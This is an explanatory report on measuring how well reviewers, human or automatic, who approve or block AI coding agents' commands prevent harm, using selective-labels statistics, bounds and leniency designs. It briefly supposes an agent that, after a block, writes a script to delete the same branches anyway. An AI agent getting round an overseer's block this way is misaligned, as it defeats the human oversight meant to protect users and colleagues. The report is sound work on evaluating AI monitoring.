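# Evaluating AI oversight decisions when outcomes are observed only for approved actions

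## Why blocked actions leave no record of what they would have done

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs software on a person's behalf. Some of the commands it proposes could destroy work or leak secrets, so many agents need approval from a reviewer, either a person or an automatic system, before they run a command. Anyone who relies on a reviewer will want to know how much harm and how much useful work it stops, but a blocked action never runs, so nobody sees what it would have done. Records of bail, lending and medical testing decisions have the same gap. Economists and statisticians have studied those records for decades and have found ways to work around the gap, all of which require assumptions.

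Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a typical case, adapted from the company's log of incidents. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on the same code, and they can be local, on the user's machine, or remote, on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the remote branches and issued a command to delete those whose names matched a pattern. Claude Code used to require the user's approval for such commands by default, but on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans an automatic reviewer now decides instead, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic designed the reviewer to block this command because the user may have meant only the local branches.

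Suppose an overseer blocks an AI agent's command to delete remote branches. The branches may have held only finished, forgotten work, in which case the block delayed the user by a few minutes. Or one of them may have held a month of a colleague's unfinished work. In both cases, the log contains only the command, the time and the word "blocked".

### Two outcomes for every action

Before the reviewer decides anything, a proposed action already has two possible futures. The outcome if approved is what would follow if the action ran, and the outcome if blocked is what would follow if it did not. Statisticians call the pair potential outcomes, an idea that Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, credit to Neyman's work of 1923 and Rubin's of 1974. If Y(approve) and Y(block) stand for the damage in the two cases, the harm of the action is the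 difference between them:

harm = Y(approve) − Y(block)

If deleting the branches would give a colleague 30 hours of rework, and blocking the deletion would harm nobody, the harm of the command is 30 hours.

The second term is needed because harm can still occur after a block. Claude Code responds to each denial by telling the agent to find a safer path, and it calls in a human only after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. If the agent then writes a script that deletes the same branches, the colleague still loses 30 hours. Y(block) equals Y(approve), so the harm of the first command is zero. The difference can also be negative, for example when a reviewer blocks an urgent security fix and leaves the user worse off than approval would have.

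*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines an action as harming someone to the extent that the person would have been better off under some default action, which for a reviewer is naturally the block. It measures harm and benefit separately. Harm counts only the cases that the action made worse, benefit counts only those it made better, and the average difference in how well people fare equals benefit minus harm. The paper's example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way 80 patients in 100 survive, but the second treatment kills 10 who would have recovered without it, while the first kills none. A net figure for a batch of approved commands can likewise hide one deleted database behind ten repaired servers, so it is safer to count harmful actions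 one at a time.

Most work on this problem simplifies it by treating the outcome of blocking an action as fixed. In the lending example in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), an applicant whom the bank refuses cannot default on the loan, so the outcome of refusal has a known value and drops out of the sum. For agents, this assumption is an approximation, and it is weakest where the agent can try again. Under this assumption, an action is harmful if it would do damage when allowed to run, and harmless otherwise. Even then, a live log contains at most one of the two outcomes for any action, whereas in *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) could restore a simulated office to an earlier state and run it forward both with the action approved and with it blocked.

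### The four possible results

An action is harmful or harmless, and the reviewer approves it or blocks it. That makes four results.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer blocks |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful action** | Missed harm: the damage goes on record | Prevented harm: no outcome to record |
| **Harmless action** | Work done as intended: on record | False block: no outcome to record |

A missed harm is a harmful action that the reviewer approved, and a false block is a harmless action that the reviewer blocked. The log records how many approved actions were harmful and how many were harmless. It records only the total number of blocked actions, so we can't tell how many were prevented harms and how many were false blocks.

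Ben-Michael and colleagues define a decision-maker's ability by just this table, which in machine learning goes by the name of a confusion matrix. The unusual feature is that one axis is a potential outcome, and half of its entries are missing. The measure that matters most for safety is the detection rate, the share of all harmful actions that a reviewer blocks:

detection rate = prevented harms ÷ (prevented harms + missed harms)

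The log records missed harms but not prevented ones, which appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the detection rate. The share of harmless actions that the reviewer blocks has the same problem, because its numerator is the number of false blocks. Anthropic calls this share the "false positive rate" and reports detection as a "false-negative rate", the fraction of dangerous actions that get through, which is one minus the detection rate.

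Even for approved actions, the records can miss harm. If an agent copies a password to the wrong server, the damage may happen months later, or somewhere that nobody connects with the copying. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) treat the use of a recorded outcome as an imperfect stand-in for the one people care about as a separate problem from missing outcomes, and they point out that the two can interact. In a well-known example from criminal justice, courts record re-arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. For simplicity, we can first assume that every harm from an approved action is discovered, though even then we have no record of what blocked actions would have done.

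### Where the name comes from

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave the problem its current name. In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Labels are selective when past decisions determine which cases have one. The paper's main example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. A defendant held in jail has no chance to skip trial, so the record cannot show whether they would have. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested their remedy on data from criminal justice, health care and insurance.

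Lenders had already met this problem. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that the credit industry uses the term "reject inference" for trying to work out how refused applicants would have repaid. A German bank whose records appear in *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default, a rate of 4.2%. The other 5,780 have no repayment record, and 4.2% is a poor guess for them because the bank turned away the applicants it thought most likely to default. An earlier analysis of the same records, co-written by the same author, corrected for the missing applicants. *The price of a weak shadow variable* argues that the data do not determine what that analysis was correcting for.

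Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* uses the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) as its example. Doctors recommend a biopsy, which determines whether a man has prostate cancer, only if his PSA is above a threshold such as 4 nanograms per millilitre. Cancers in men below the threshold mostly go undetected, so a naive count of the cancers the test missed will be far too low.

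The PSA case and the bail case look alike but are hard for different reasons. When doctors use a fixed PSA threshold to decide who gets a biopsy, hardly any man with a low reading has one, so any claim about such men is an extrapolation from men with higher readings. Judges are less consistent, and may release one of two defendants with similar files and jail the other. This makes it possible to estimate what the jailed defendant would have done from what the released one did, but the estimate can be wrong because the judge saw more than the file. If the jailed defendant had muttered a threat in the courtroom, for example, the estimate will make him look safer than he was.

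Reviewers of agents can also have reasons that the log doesn't record. Two commands to delete branches may look identical in the log, though one user approved because she knew the branches were no longer in use and another refused because he had seen a colleague working on one that morning. An analyst who assumes the blocked command would have been as harmless as the approved one will count a prevented harm as a false block. Methods for selective labels differ from ordinary prediction largely in trying not to assume that cases that look alike in the log would have had the same outcome.

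### Three reviewers

At a hypothetical company, agents propose actions, and the company randomly assigns 10,000 of them to each of three reviewers.

| Reviewer | Approved | Harmful among the approved | Blocked | Harm rate among the approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 9,800 | 120 | 200 | 1.22% |
| Middle | 9,500 | 80 | 500 | 0.84% |
| Strict | 9,000 | 40 | 1,000 | 0.44% |

A reviewer's strictness is the share of comparable actions that the reviewer blocks, which is 2%, 5% or 10% here. Leniency is the share approved. The actions must be comparable because a reviewer who handles only requests to tidy up text files will block less than one who guards the customer database, and that gap would reflect the actions they receive more than how readily they block. Assigning actions at random removes this difference. Real counts would also vary by chance, so a second batch of 10,000 might give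 the strict reviewer 33 missed harms or 48. For now, we ignore this sampling error and treat the figures as exact, as if each reviewer had seen an unlimited number of actions in these proportions.

Managers would probably reach for one of two figures in this table to judge a reviewer, and neither measures accuracy.

The approval rate measures how often a reviewer approves actions, not whether those approvals were wise. A machine that blocked every tenth action regardless of content would have the same 90% approval rate as the strict reviewer. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and it links this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop reading what they approve. Fatigue may well be the cause, but the 93% rate alone is not enough to show it, because careful users who faced mostly harmless requests would approve just as often.

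The harm rate among approved actions at least measures outcomes, but it leaves out everything the reviewer blocked. Someone who approved only the hundred most trivial requests out of 10,000 could have a harm rate of zero while bringing the company's work to a halt. The rate also doesn't show how much danger the reviewer caught. The middle reviewer approved 9,500 actions, 80 of which did harm, for a harm rate of 0.84%. If 80 of the 500 blocked actions would also have done harm, then there were 160 harmful actions in all, the reviewer caught half of them, and 420 of the blocks were false. If 160 of the blocked actions would have done harm, then there were 240 harmful actions, the reviewer caught two thirds of them, and 340 of the blocks were false. The log would be the same in both cases, and collecting more of this reviewer's decisions would not help to choose between them.

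### A gap on one side only

Missing outcomes make some decisions harder to check than others. D'Amour encountered this as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning in decisions on very small loans. Human loan officers had made all the past decisions. It was easy to check the new system where it was more stringent than the officers, because if it predicted a default on a loan they had granted, the repayment record showed whether the prediction was right. But there was no repayment record for loans that the system would have granted and the officers had refused.

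The same thing happens to anyone who wants to replace the middle reviewer. Consider a proposed rule that keeps all 500 existing blocks and also blocks 200 of the actions that the middle reviewer approved. Each of the 200 has a recorded outcome. If 30 of them did harm and 170 did not, the company knows that the new rule would have led to 30 fewer missed harms and 170 more false blocks. It doesn't need to know anything about the original 500 to make this comparison, because both rules block them. But the detection rates of both rules remain unknown.

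If a looser rule released 200 of the 500 blocked actions, it could cause anywhere from 0 to 200 new harms, and nothing in the log would narrow that range. D'Amour describes such cases, which the old reviewer blocked and the new rule would approve, as an "ambiguous set". Most realistic proposals include some of them, because a new automatic reviewer will seldom be stricter than the old one on every kind of action. It will usually block some actions that the old one approved and approve some that the old one blocked, and the log can be used to test only the newly blocked actions.

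An organisation that learns only from its log is therefore likely to become stricter over time. Every missed harm appears in the log and gives somebody a reason to add a restriction. Once the restriction is in place, the organisation no longer observes the outcomes that might have shown it to be unnecessary. Complaints from users whose work has stopped create pressure to loosen restrictions, and in some companies that pressure may be stronger, but a complaint about an annoying block doesn't show that the blocked action was safe.

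### What chance assignment adds

With a single reviewer's log, the company could learn little more. The company with three reviewers has additional information because cases were assigned to them at random. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, a paper first posted in 2023, treats decision-makers with different rules as an instrument. In economics and causal statistics, an instrument is something that shifts the decision, is unrelated to the risk of the case, and affects the outcome only through the decision.

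Random assignment of reviewers appears to meet all the conditions. The strict reviewer is five times as likely as the lenient one to block an action. Because the assignment is random, it is unrelated to how dangerous the action is. And a command to delete a branch deletes the same branch whoever approves it, provided that the reviewer only approves or blocks.

The lenient reviewer's 10,000 actions therefore contained as many harmful actions as the strict reviewer's 10,000, and the same mixture of every other kind. The strict reviewer blocked 1,000 actions, so none of those has a recorded outcome. The lenient reviewer blocked only 200, so outcomes exist for at least 800 actions like those the strict reviewer blocked, but these actions are not marked among the lenient reviewer's 9,800 approvals. How much we can learn from them depends on what we assume about how the reviewers differ, and *Learning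 with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* describes the conditions for recovering a rule's exact error rate as overly strong.

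## What random assignment of reviewers shows without further assumptions

Analysts who have only a decision log usually try to fill in the missing outcomes. They may count every blocked action as harmful, use the recorded details to predict what blocked actions would have done, or trust the reviewers wherever they all agree. Each method depends on an assumption that analysts cannot confirm from a single reviewer's log. Random assignment allows some conclusions without these assumptions. It also shows that the simplest method, counting every blocked action as harmful, is wrong.

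### Filling in the missing outcomes

The company assigned actions at random, so all three reviewers in the example received the same number of harmful ones. Counting every blocked action as harmful contradicts this. It assumes that reviewers never make a false block, and it implies that the lenient reviewer received 320 harmful actions, the middle one 580 and the strict one 1,040. The strict reviewer would then have prevented 1,000 harms and missed 40, a detection rate of 96%, compared with 62.5% for the lenient reviewer. Someone who blocked everything would score 100%. Counting every blocked action as harmless also contradicts random assignment, because it implies that the lenient, middle and strict reviewers received 120, 80 and 40 harmful actions.

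A more careful analyst would use the recorded features of each action, such as the type of command and the files it touches, to predict its outcome. The analyst fits a statistical model to the approved actions, whose outcomes are on record, and applies it to the blocked ones. A common variant gives extra weight to approved actions that resemble blocked ones. If a reviewer approves a quarter of the commands of some type, each approved command of that type counts four times, once for itself and three times for blocked commands like it. Both methods assume that the reviewer approves at least some actions of every kind, since otherwise some kinds would have no recorded outcomes. They also assume that among actions with the same recorded features, the reviewer's choice is unrelated to what the action would do.

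That last assumption fails when the reviewer knows something that the log leaves out. Suppose that 1,000 requests to delete a branch look identical in the log. The reviewer blocks 100 of them after seeing a colleague working on the branch, and 50 of those deletions would have destroyed work. The reviewer approves the other 900, and 9 of them do harm. An analyst who applies the 1% harm rate among approved deletions to the blocked ones will estimate that only 1 of the 100 was harmful. The analyst will then conclude that the reviewer caught 1 of 10 harmful deletions, when the reviewer caught 50 of 59, or 85%. A larger log would make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. The better the reviewer's private information, the safer the approved actions will be, so this method makes well-informed reviewers look worse than they are.

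*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* describes a test of the weighting method on 10,459 home loans with recorded repayment outcomes. The researchers simulated ten loan officers whose decisions depended partly on information withheld from the analyst, then hid the outcomes of the loans these officers refused. Models trained with the weights predicted repayment about as well as models trained on the approved loans without any correction. Models that also used the officer's identity did better, and their advantage grew as the withheld information had more influence on the officers' decisions.

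Doctors also know things about patients that aren't in the record. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who can see how much pain a patient is in. Tested patients may therefore differ from untested ones even if their records match. The paper's remedy is to use an outside figure for how common the disease is. In records of 54,746 younger British women, 51% had a mammogram within ten years, and doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 3% of those. If 2% of all the women develop breast cancer, as the researchers assumed from published statistics, the rate among the untested women is about 1%. The company in our example has no outside figure for the share of its agents' actions that are harmful, but it does know that this share is the same for all three reviewers.

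An analyst can also partly trust the recorded features. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, ask the analyst to limit how far the harm rate among blocked cases could differ from the rate among approved cases with the same features. Allowing no difference gives the feature-based repair, and setting no limit gives the worst case. For example, an analyst might judge that the middle reviewer's blocked actions were at most 20 times as likely to be harmful as the approved ones. Since 0.84% of the approved actions were harmful, at most 17% of the 500 blocked actions would be, or about 84.

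The factor of 20 is a guess, but it is stated explicitly, so analysts can calculate how large it would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Rambachan and colleagues did something similar with loan applications to a large Australian bank. If the analyst ignores unrecorded information, a credit score appears more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They calculated how much refused applicants would have to differ from accepted ones for this gap to disappear, and left readers to judge whether a difference of that size was plausible.

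### When all the experts agree

Recorded features don't help with cases that nobody ever approves. In New Hampshire, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so courts there may have no record of how such defendants behave when released. For such cases, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) suggests a method that first predicts how likely experts are to make the decision that reveals an outcome. Where that probability is very low, the method fills in the missing outcome with the experts' own prediction.

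The researchers tried this on records from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and the outcome was whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years. Filling in outcomes made little difference to overall performance on the real data, probably because the workers rejected few referrals with near certainty. It helped much more on a partly simulated version of the data, but the researchers had built that version so that the workers were right whenever they confidently rejected a referral, which is the assumption in question.

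Usually only one expert sees each case, so the analyst has to estimate whether experts would agree. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, train a model to predict the experts' decisions and then estimate how much each expert's past decisions influence a given prediction. If the model predicts a decision with high confidence and that confidence doesn't depend on just one or two experts, they infer that the experts agree. They acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that the observed data alone can't rule this out. For example, if every reviewer at a company blocks any command that contains the word "production", they may be doing so from experience or out of a habit that nobody has checked.

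### The worst case for each reviewer

Without any of these repairs, the log still sets limits. The harmful actions that a reviewer received include at least the harms on record, and at most those harms plus every action the reviewer blocked:

missed harms ≤ harmful actions received ≤ missed harms + blocked actions

These are the bounds, the lowest and highest values consistent with the data. Rambachan and colleagues trace bounds of this kind to work that the economist Charles Manski published from 1989 onwards. The bounds for the three reviewers are as follows.

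| Reviewer | Missed harms | Blocked actions | Fewest harmful actions per 10,000 | Most harmful actions per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 120 | 200 | 120 | 320 |
| Middle | 80 | 500 | 80 | 580 |
| Strict | 40 | 1,000 | 40 | 1,040 |

The strict reviewer's log is nearly useless by itself, since it allows a harm rate from 0.4% to 10.4%. But because reviewers were assigned at random, all three ranges apply to the same number, the count of harmful actions per 10,000. That count is at least 120, because the lenient reviewer's batch contained 120 recorded harmful actions, and at most 320, because the lenient reviewer approved 9,680 actions that did no harm.

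With any number of reviewers, the range runs from the highest lower limit to the lowest upper limit. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* proves that narrowing this range requires a further assumption. In the example, the three logs are consistent with both ends of the range, 120 and 320 harmful actions. If there were 120, the lenient reviewer blocked none of them, the middle one blocked 40 and the strict one blocked 80. If there were 320, they blocked 200, 240 and 280.

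The same paper has a formula for a single number in place of a range, at the price of an extra assumption. With two reviewers, the formula divides the difference in missed harms by the difference in approvals. For the lenient and strict reviewers this is 80 ÷ 800, or 10%, which would mean 1,000 harmful actions in every 10,000. The bounds have already ruled that out. Here the formula's assumption amounts to saying that the two reviewers differ no more over dangerous actions than over safe ones. One would hope that reviewers don't behave like that, and these three evidently don't. (Under a different assumption, 10% is the harm rate among only those actions that the strict reviewer would block and the lenient one would approve.)

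### What this implies about detection

From the limits on the total number of harmful actions, we can calculate limits on each reviewer's detection rate. The strict reviewer missed 40 harmful actions, and therefore blocked 80 (67%) if the total was 120, or 280 (87.5%) if it was 320.

| Reviewer | Detection rate, from that reviewer's log alone | Detection rate, from all three logs | False blocks, from all three logs |
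|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0 to 62.5% | 0 to 62.5% | 0 to 200 |
| Middle | 0 to 86% | 33% to 75% | 260 to 460 |
| Strict | 0 to 96% | 67% to 87.5% | 720 to 920 |

The strict reviewer's log alone was compatible with the reviewer having caught no harmful actions. With the other reviewers' logs, the company learns that the strict reviewer caught at least two thirds of them, and that at least 720 of this reviewer's 1,000 blocks stopped harmless work. The company can infer the figure of 720 without running any of the blocked actions, because the lenient reviewer approved so many actions that did no harm.

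The company learns nothing new about the lenient reviewer from the comparison, because in this example both limits on the total number of harmful actions came from that reviewer's own log. The company still can't tell whether the lenient reviewer catches most of the harmful actions or none of them. To find out, it would need outcomes for some of the 200 actions that even this reviewer blocked.

The strict reviewer has a higher detection rate than the middle reviewer, even though their ranges overlap. Whatever the total number of harmful actions, the strict reviewer caught 40 more. For example, the middle reviewer reaches 75% only if there were 320 harmful actions, and in that case the strict reviewer caught 87.5%. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) makes the same point about choosing between classifiers when many correct answers are missing. A missing answer is the same for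 every candidate, so it is better to calculate limits on the difference between two candidates than to compare separate limits for each. Separate limits are valid, but they can overlap even when the data show which candidate is better.

### Comparing two reviewers exactly

Ben-Michael and colleagues take this idea further. They prove that random assignment reveals exactly how much two decision-makers differ in error cost, even though it doesn't reveal the error cost of either one. If a missed harm costs 1 and a false block costs c, then:

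error cost = missed harms + c × false blocks

The log records missed harms, so the company can subtract one reviewer's from the other's. The strict reviewer had 40 and the lenient one 120, a difference of 80. False blocks are harder, since no log records them. But every harmless action ends up either approved, in which case it is on record, or falsely blocked. Both reviewers received the same number of harmless actions, so if one of them approved 720 fewer, that reviewer must have falsely blocked 720 more. The lenient reviewer approved 9,680 harmless actions and the strict one 8,960, and the difference is indeed 720. The unknown total has dropped out, which leaves:

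strict reviewer's error cost − lenient reviewer's error cost = −80 + 720c

The strict reviewer is therefore better if c is less than one ninth, which means that a missed harm is more than nine times as bad as a false block. If an average false block wastes ten minutes, the strict reviewer is better when the average harm is worse than losing an hour and a half of somebody's time.

Both differences are net figures. The strict reviewer may have approved some harmful actions that the lenient one would have blocked, as long as the strict one blocked 80 more overall. The theorem doesn't identify which individual actions the two would have treated differently, so it doesn't require the strict reviewer to block everything the lenient one would.

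Including the middle reviewer changes the advice. Compared with the lenient reviewer, the middle one blocks 40 more harmful actions and 260 more harmless ones, which is worthwhile if one harm is worse than 6.5 false blocks. Going from the middle reviewer to the strict one prevents another 40 harms but adds 460 false blocks, or 11.5 for each harm prevented. A company that considers one harm as bad as nine false blocks would be indifferent between the lenient and strict reviewers, and should choose the middle one over both.

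D’Amour points out in his commentary on the theorem that people who already track approval rates and failure rates have everything they need. In terms of those two figures, the difference in error cost is:

(1 + c) × difference in missed harms − c × difference in approvals

Here the first term is (1 + c) × (−80) and the second is −c × (−800), so the sum is again −80 + 720c. With random assignment, the two figures are enough to rank two reviewers once somebody has decided how much weight to give a false block. D'Amour adds that the harms from false blocks and missed harms often fall on different people. In lending, the bank pays for a default, while the applicant bears most of the harm from a mistaken refusal. An agent's user would notice most false blocks at once, but the damage from a missed harm might fall on a colleague or a customer.

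The result requires that reviewers be randomly assigned and assumes that they affect the outcome only through their decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues also assume that the assignment of one case doesn't affect decisions in another. Real counts also vary by chance. With 120 missed harms against 40, a 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 55 to 105, so the nine-to-one ratio would be only approximate.

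Counting harms also treats them all as equally bad, but a company may worry mainly about a few disasters. *Hidden Tails* (2026) derives bounds for the average loss in the worst few percent of cases (called conditional value at risk in finance). These bounds can be extremely wide. Suppose that no action could cost more than $1 million, and that the company wants to know the average loss over the worst 1% of actions, which is 100 in every 10,000. The lenient reviewer blocked 200. The log doesn't record what those would have cost, so 100 of them might have cost $1 million each. The upper bound is therefore $1 million, which the company knew before collecting any data. The paper also ranks missing outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to the cost of observing it.

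### Rules that have never made a live decision

Companies will often want to evaluate an automatic rule before they let it decide anything. D'Amour notes that such a rule has one advantage over a person, because an analyst can run it on old cases. Nobody can find out what a human reviewer would have decided in those cases under slightly different conditions. The only outcomes missing are those of actions that the rule would approve and the live reviewer blocked.

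With one live reviewer, all the uncertainty comes from those actions. If one of them is harmful, only the rule makes an error, with a loss of 1, and if it is harmless, only the reviewer made an error, with a loss of c. The difference in loss between the rule and the reviewer therefore has a range whose width is (1 + c) times the number of such actions.

Two randomly assigned reviewers can narrow the range further. Suppose that one reviewer is permissive and another is more precise, and that a new rule would approve 1,000 of the actions in each reviewer's batch. (These are not the reviewers of the main example.)

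| Reviewer | Of the rule's 1,000 approvals, also approved by the reviewer | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 900 | 30 | 870 |
| Precise | 890 | 5 | 885 |

The permissive reviewer's log alone gives a range of 30 to 130 for the number of harmful actions the rule would let through, and the precise reviewer's gives 5 to 115. Since both batches contain the same mixture of actions, both ranges must hold, so the true number lies between 30 and 115. The lower limit comes from the permissive reviewer, who let more harmful actions through, and the upper limit from the precise reviewer, who approved more of the harmless ones.

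We can't resolve the remaining 85 actions by adding up both reviewers' approvals, because no action went to both reviewers and we can't tell how far their approvals overlap. The precise reviewer's 885 harmless approvals may be the same sort of action as the permissive reviewer's 870, or partly different, so adding them together could count the same sort twice. Harmful and harmless actions can't overlap, so we can safely add the larger harmful count to the larger harmless one. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that no method can do better without more assumptions.

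D’Amour compares this with an earlier approach, contraction, which tests a new rule only on the most lenient reviewer's approvals. In this example, using the most lenient reviewer alone leaves 100 of the rule's approvals unresolved, and combining the reviewers leaves 85. Combining reviewers helps only when the two limits on the total come from different reviewers. If the most lenient reviewer approves both the largest number of harmful actions and the largest number of harmless ones, as in the main example, the other reviewers don't narrow the limits.

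A company may mainly want to know whether to replace its current rule with an alternative, which can be easier to determine than how good either rule is. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, assume that the current rule's decision was correct wherever the outcome is missing, which is the assumption most favorable to that rule. If the alternative still makes fewer errors, it makes fewer errors whatever the missing outcomes are.

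Suppose the middle reviewer is an automatic rule. An alternative would block 60 of the actions the rule approved, of which 45 did harm, and release 20 of the actions it blocked. If both kinds of error count equally, the new blocks reduce errors by 30, with 45 fewer missed harms and 15 more false blocks. Even if all 20 released actions are harmful, the alternative makes 10 fewer errors overall, so the company could adopt it without learning what any of the 20 would have done.

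Liu and colleagues prove a more ambitious version for two groups of people. If the current rule falls short of the best available trade-off between accuracy and fairness under every possible set of missing outcomes, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever those outcomes are. They measure fairness by the difference in how often the two groups receive a given decision. The result requires both good and bad recorded outcomes for every kind of case, so it doesn't cover categories that reviewers always block. The October 2026 draft doesn't yet apply the method to real data.

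### A trial in a Wisconsin court

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their theorems to a randomised trial that members of the team ran in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score calculated from the person's age and criminal history. A formula turns the score into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail. The judge received the score and recommendation in a random half of cases and decided the rest without them.

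In this report's terms, a signature bond is an approval and cash bail is a block. A missed harm is a signature bond followed by a new crime, and a false block is cash bail for someone who would not have committed one. The correspondence is loose, since some people pay cash bail and go free, and some with a signature bond stay in jail for other reasons. Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, and describe the analysis as an illustration of the method, not the trial's final result. They report the following decisions.

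| | Score recommended signature bond | Score recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge without the score** | | |
| Signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Cash bail | 89 | 149 |
| **Judge with the score** | | |
| Signature bond | 543 | 162 |
| Cash bail | 70 | 173 |

Seeing the score made the judge more likely to follow its recommendation. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases without the score and 24% with it. But the judge demanded cash bail about as often, in 25% of cases without the score and 26% with it. The researchers found no significant change in missed harms, false blocks or total errors, and they describe their estimates as relatively precise. Someone who measured only whether the judge followed the recommendations would have found an effect and might have mistaken it for an improvement.

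The trial had no group in which the score decided alone, so the researchers needed their bounds to compare it with the judge. The score would have demanded cash bail in about 36% of cases, far more often than the judge did, so in most disagreements the judge chose a signature bond and the outcome is on record. The unresolved cases are those in which the judge demanded cash bail and the score recommended a signature bond. In the group where the judge decided without seeing the score, there were 89 of these, or 9.4%. If the two kinds of error count equally, that group alone would give a range about 19 percentage points wide for the difference in error rates.

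The bounds were narrow enough to show that the score would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. The difference in missed harms was generally not significant. Whether the judge or the score is better depends on how bad each error is. The data show that the judge is better if an unnecessary demand for cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime by someone released on a signature bond. Below that ratio, they don't show which is better, and they don't show that the score is better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

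One of the paper's headings calls the score's decisions "less accurate" than human ones, which goes further than these results support for arrestees as a whole. If the two errors are equally bad (a ratio of 1), the overall comparison is undecided. The evidence that the score makes more false blocks is much stronger. For non-white arrestees, there is also evidence that the score has a higher total error rate than the judge.

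The bounds apply to any rule that can be run on old cases, so the researchers could test another rule without a new trial. They gave Llama 3, a now-outdated language model, the same information that goes into the score and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It also would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did, with no clear difference in missed harms.

The researchers also looked for a rule for when the judge should defer to the score. They evaluated each rule by its worst case, so that the score would override the judge only where this reduced errors no matter what the missing outcomes were. The best rule followed the score only for arrestees with high scores on all the risks it measures, and it reduced the error rate by 0.4 percentage points in the worst case.

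## Estimating harm among blocked actions from differences in strictness

From random assignment alone, the company could conclude only that between 120 and 320 of every 10,000 proposed actions were harmful. It can narrow that range by checking how often harm resulted from the actions that a lenient reviewer approved but a strict reviewer would have blocked. The share that caused harm is the share of the strict reviewer's extra blocks that stopped harmful actions.

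Economists call this a leniency design. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) traces the observation behind it to 1932, when criminologists in New Jersey compared trial judges who received convicted defendants at random. The harshest judge imprisoned 57.7% of them and the most lenient 33.6%. At least 136 studies have since used such differences to measure the effects of decisions, including decisions about foster care, bankruptcy and disability benefits.

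### What the comparison measures

*Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2026) explains the method with two patent examiners. Suppose we want to know whether winning a patent leads a startup to apply for more patents later. Startups with better scientists write stronger applications and would have filed more anyway, so comparing winners with losers would exaggerate the effect. But if a coin toss decides which examiner handles each application, the two examiners' applicants are alike on average. Suppose each examiner handles 100 applications, the softer one grants 70 and the tougher one grants 50, and the softer examiner's applicants later file 10 more applications in total than the tougher one's. The 20 extra patents then led to 10 extra applications, or half an application per patent.

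For agents, the outcome is recorded harm. If we assume, as before, that a blocked action does no harm, then approving a harmful action adds one harm to the record and approving a harmless one adds none. Dividing extra harms by extra approvals therefore gives the share of harmful actions among those that the lenient reviewer approves and the strict one blocks. This is the marginal harm rate:

marginal harm rate = difference in missed harms ÷ difference in approvals

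| Comparison | Extra approvals | Extra harms | Marginal harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From strict to middle | 500 | 40 | 8% |
| From middle to lenient | 300 | 40 | 13.3% |

Of the actions the strict reviewer approved, 0.44% were harmful. Of the 500 actions that the strict reviewer would block and the middle one would approve, 8% are harmful, about 18 times that rate. The rate is higher still in the next comparison, as expected if reviewers block the most dangerous actions first.

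Marginal harm rates also show why a company that considers one harm as bad as nine false blocks should choose the middle reviewer. Chyn and colleagues describe a judge who weighs both kinds of mistake and detains anyone whose probability of misconduct is above a cutoff. If a false block is c times as bad as a missed harm, the cutoff is c ÷ (1 + c). For this company, c is 1/9 and the cutoff is 10%, which lies between the two marginal harm rates. Both rates are averages, however. Some of the 500 actions may have had a 40% chance of harm and others almost none, and a reviewer who could tell them apart would do better than either the strict or the middle one.

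### The four assumptions

Let D(j) equal 1 if reviewer j would approve a given action and 0 if they would block it. Let p(j) be the share of all actions that reviewer j would approve, and let Y(approve) equal 1 if the action would do harm if it ran and 0 otherwise.

| Assumption | Formal statement | In words |
|---|---|---|
| As-good-as-random assignment | The identity of the reviewer is independent of Y(approve), Y(block) and every D(j) | Dangerous actions are no more likely to reach one reviewer than another |
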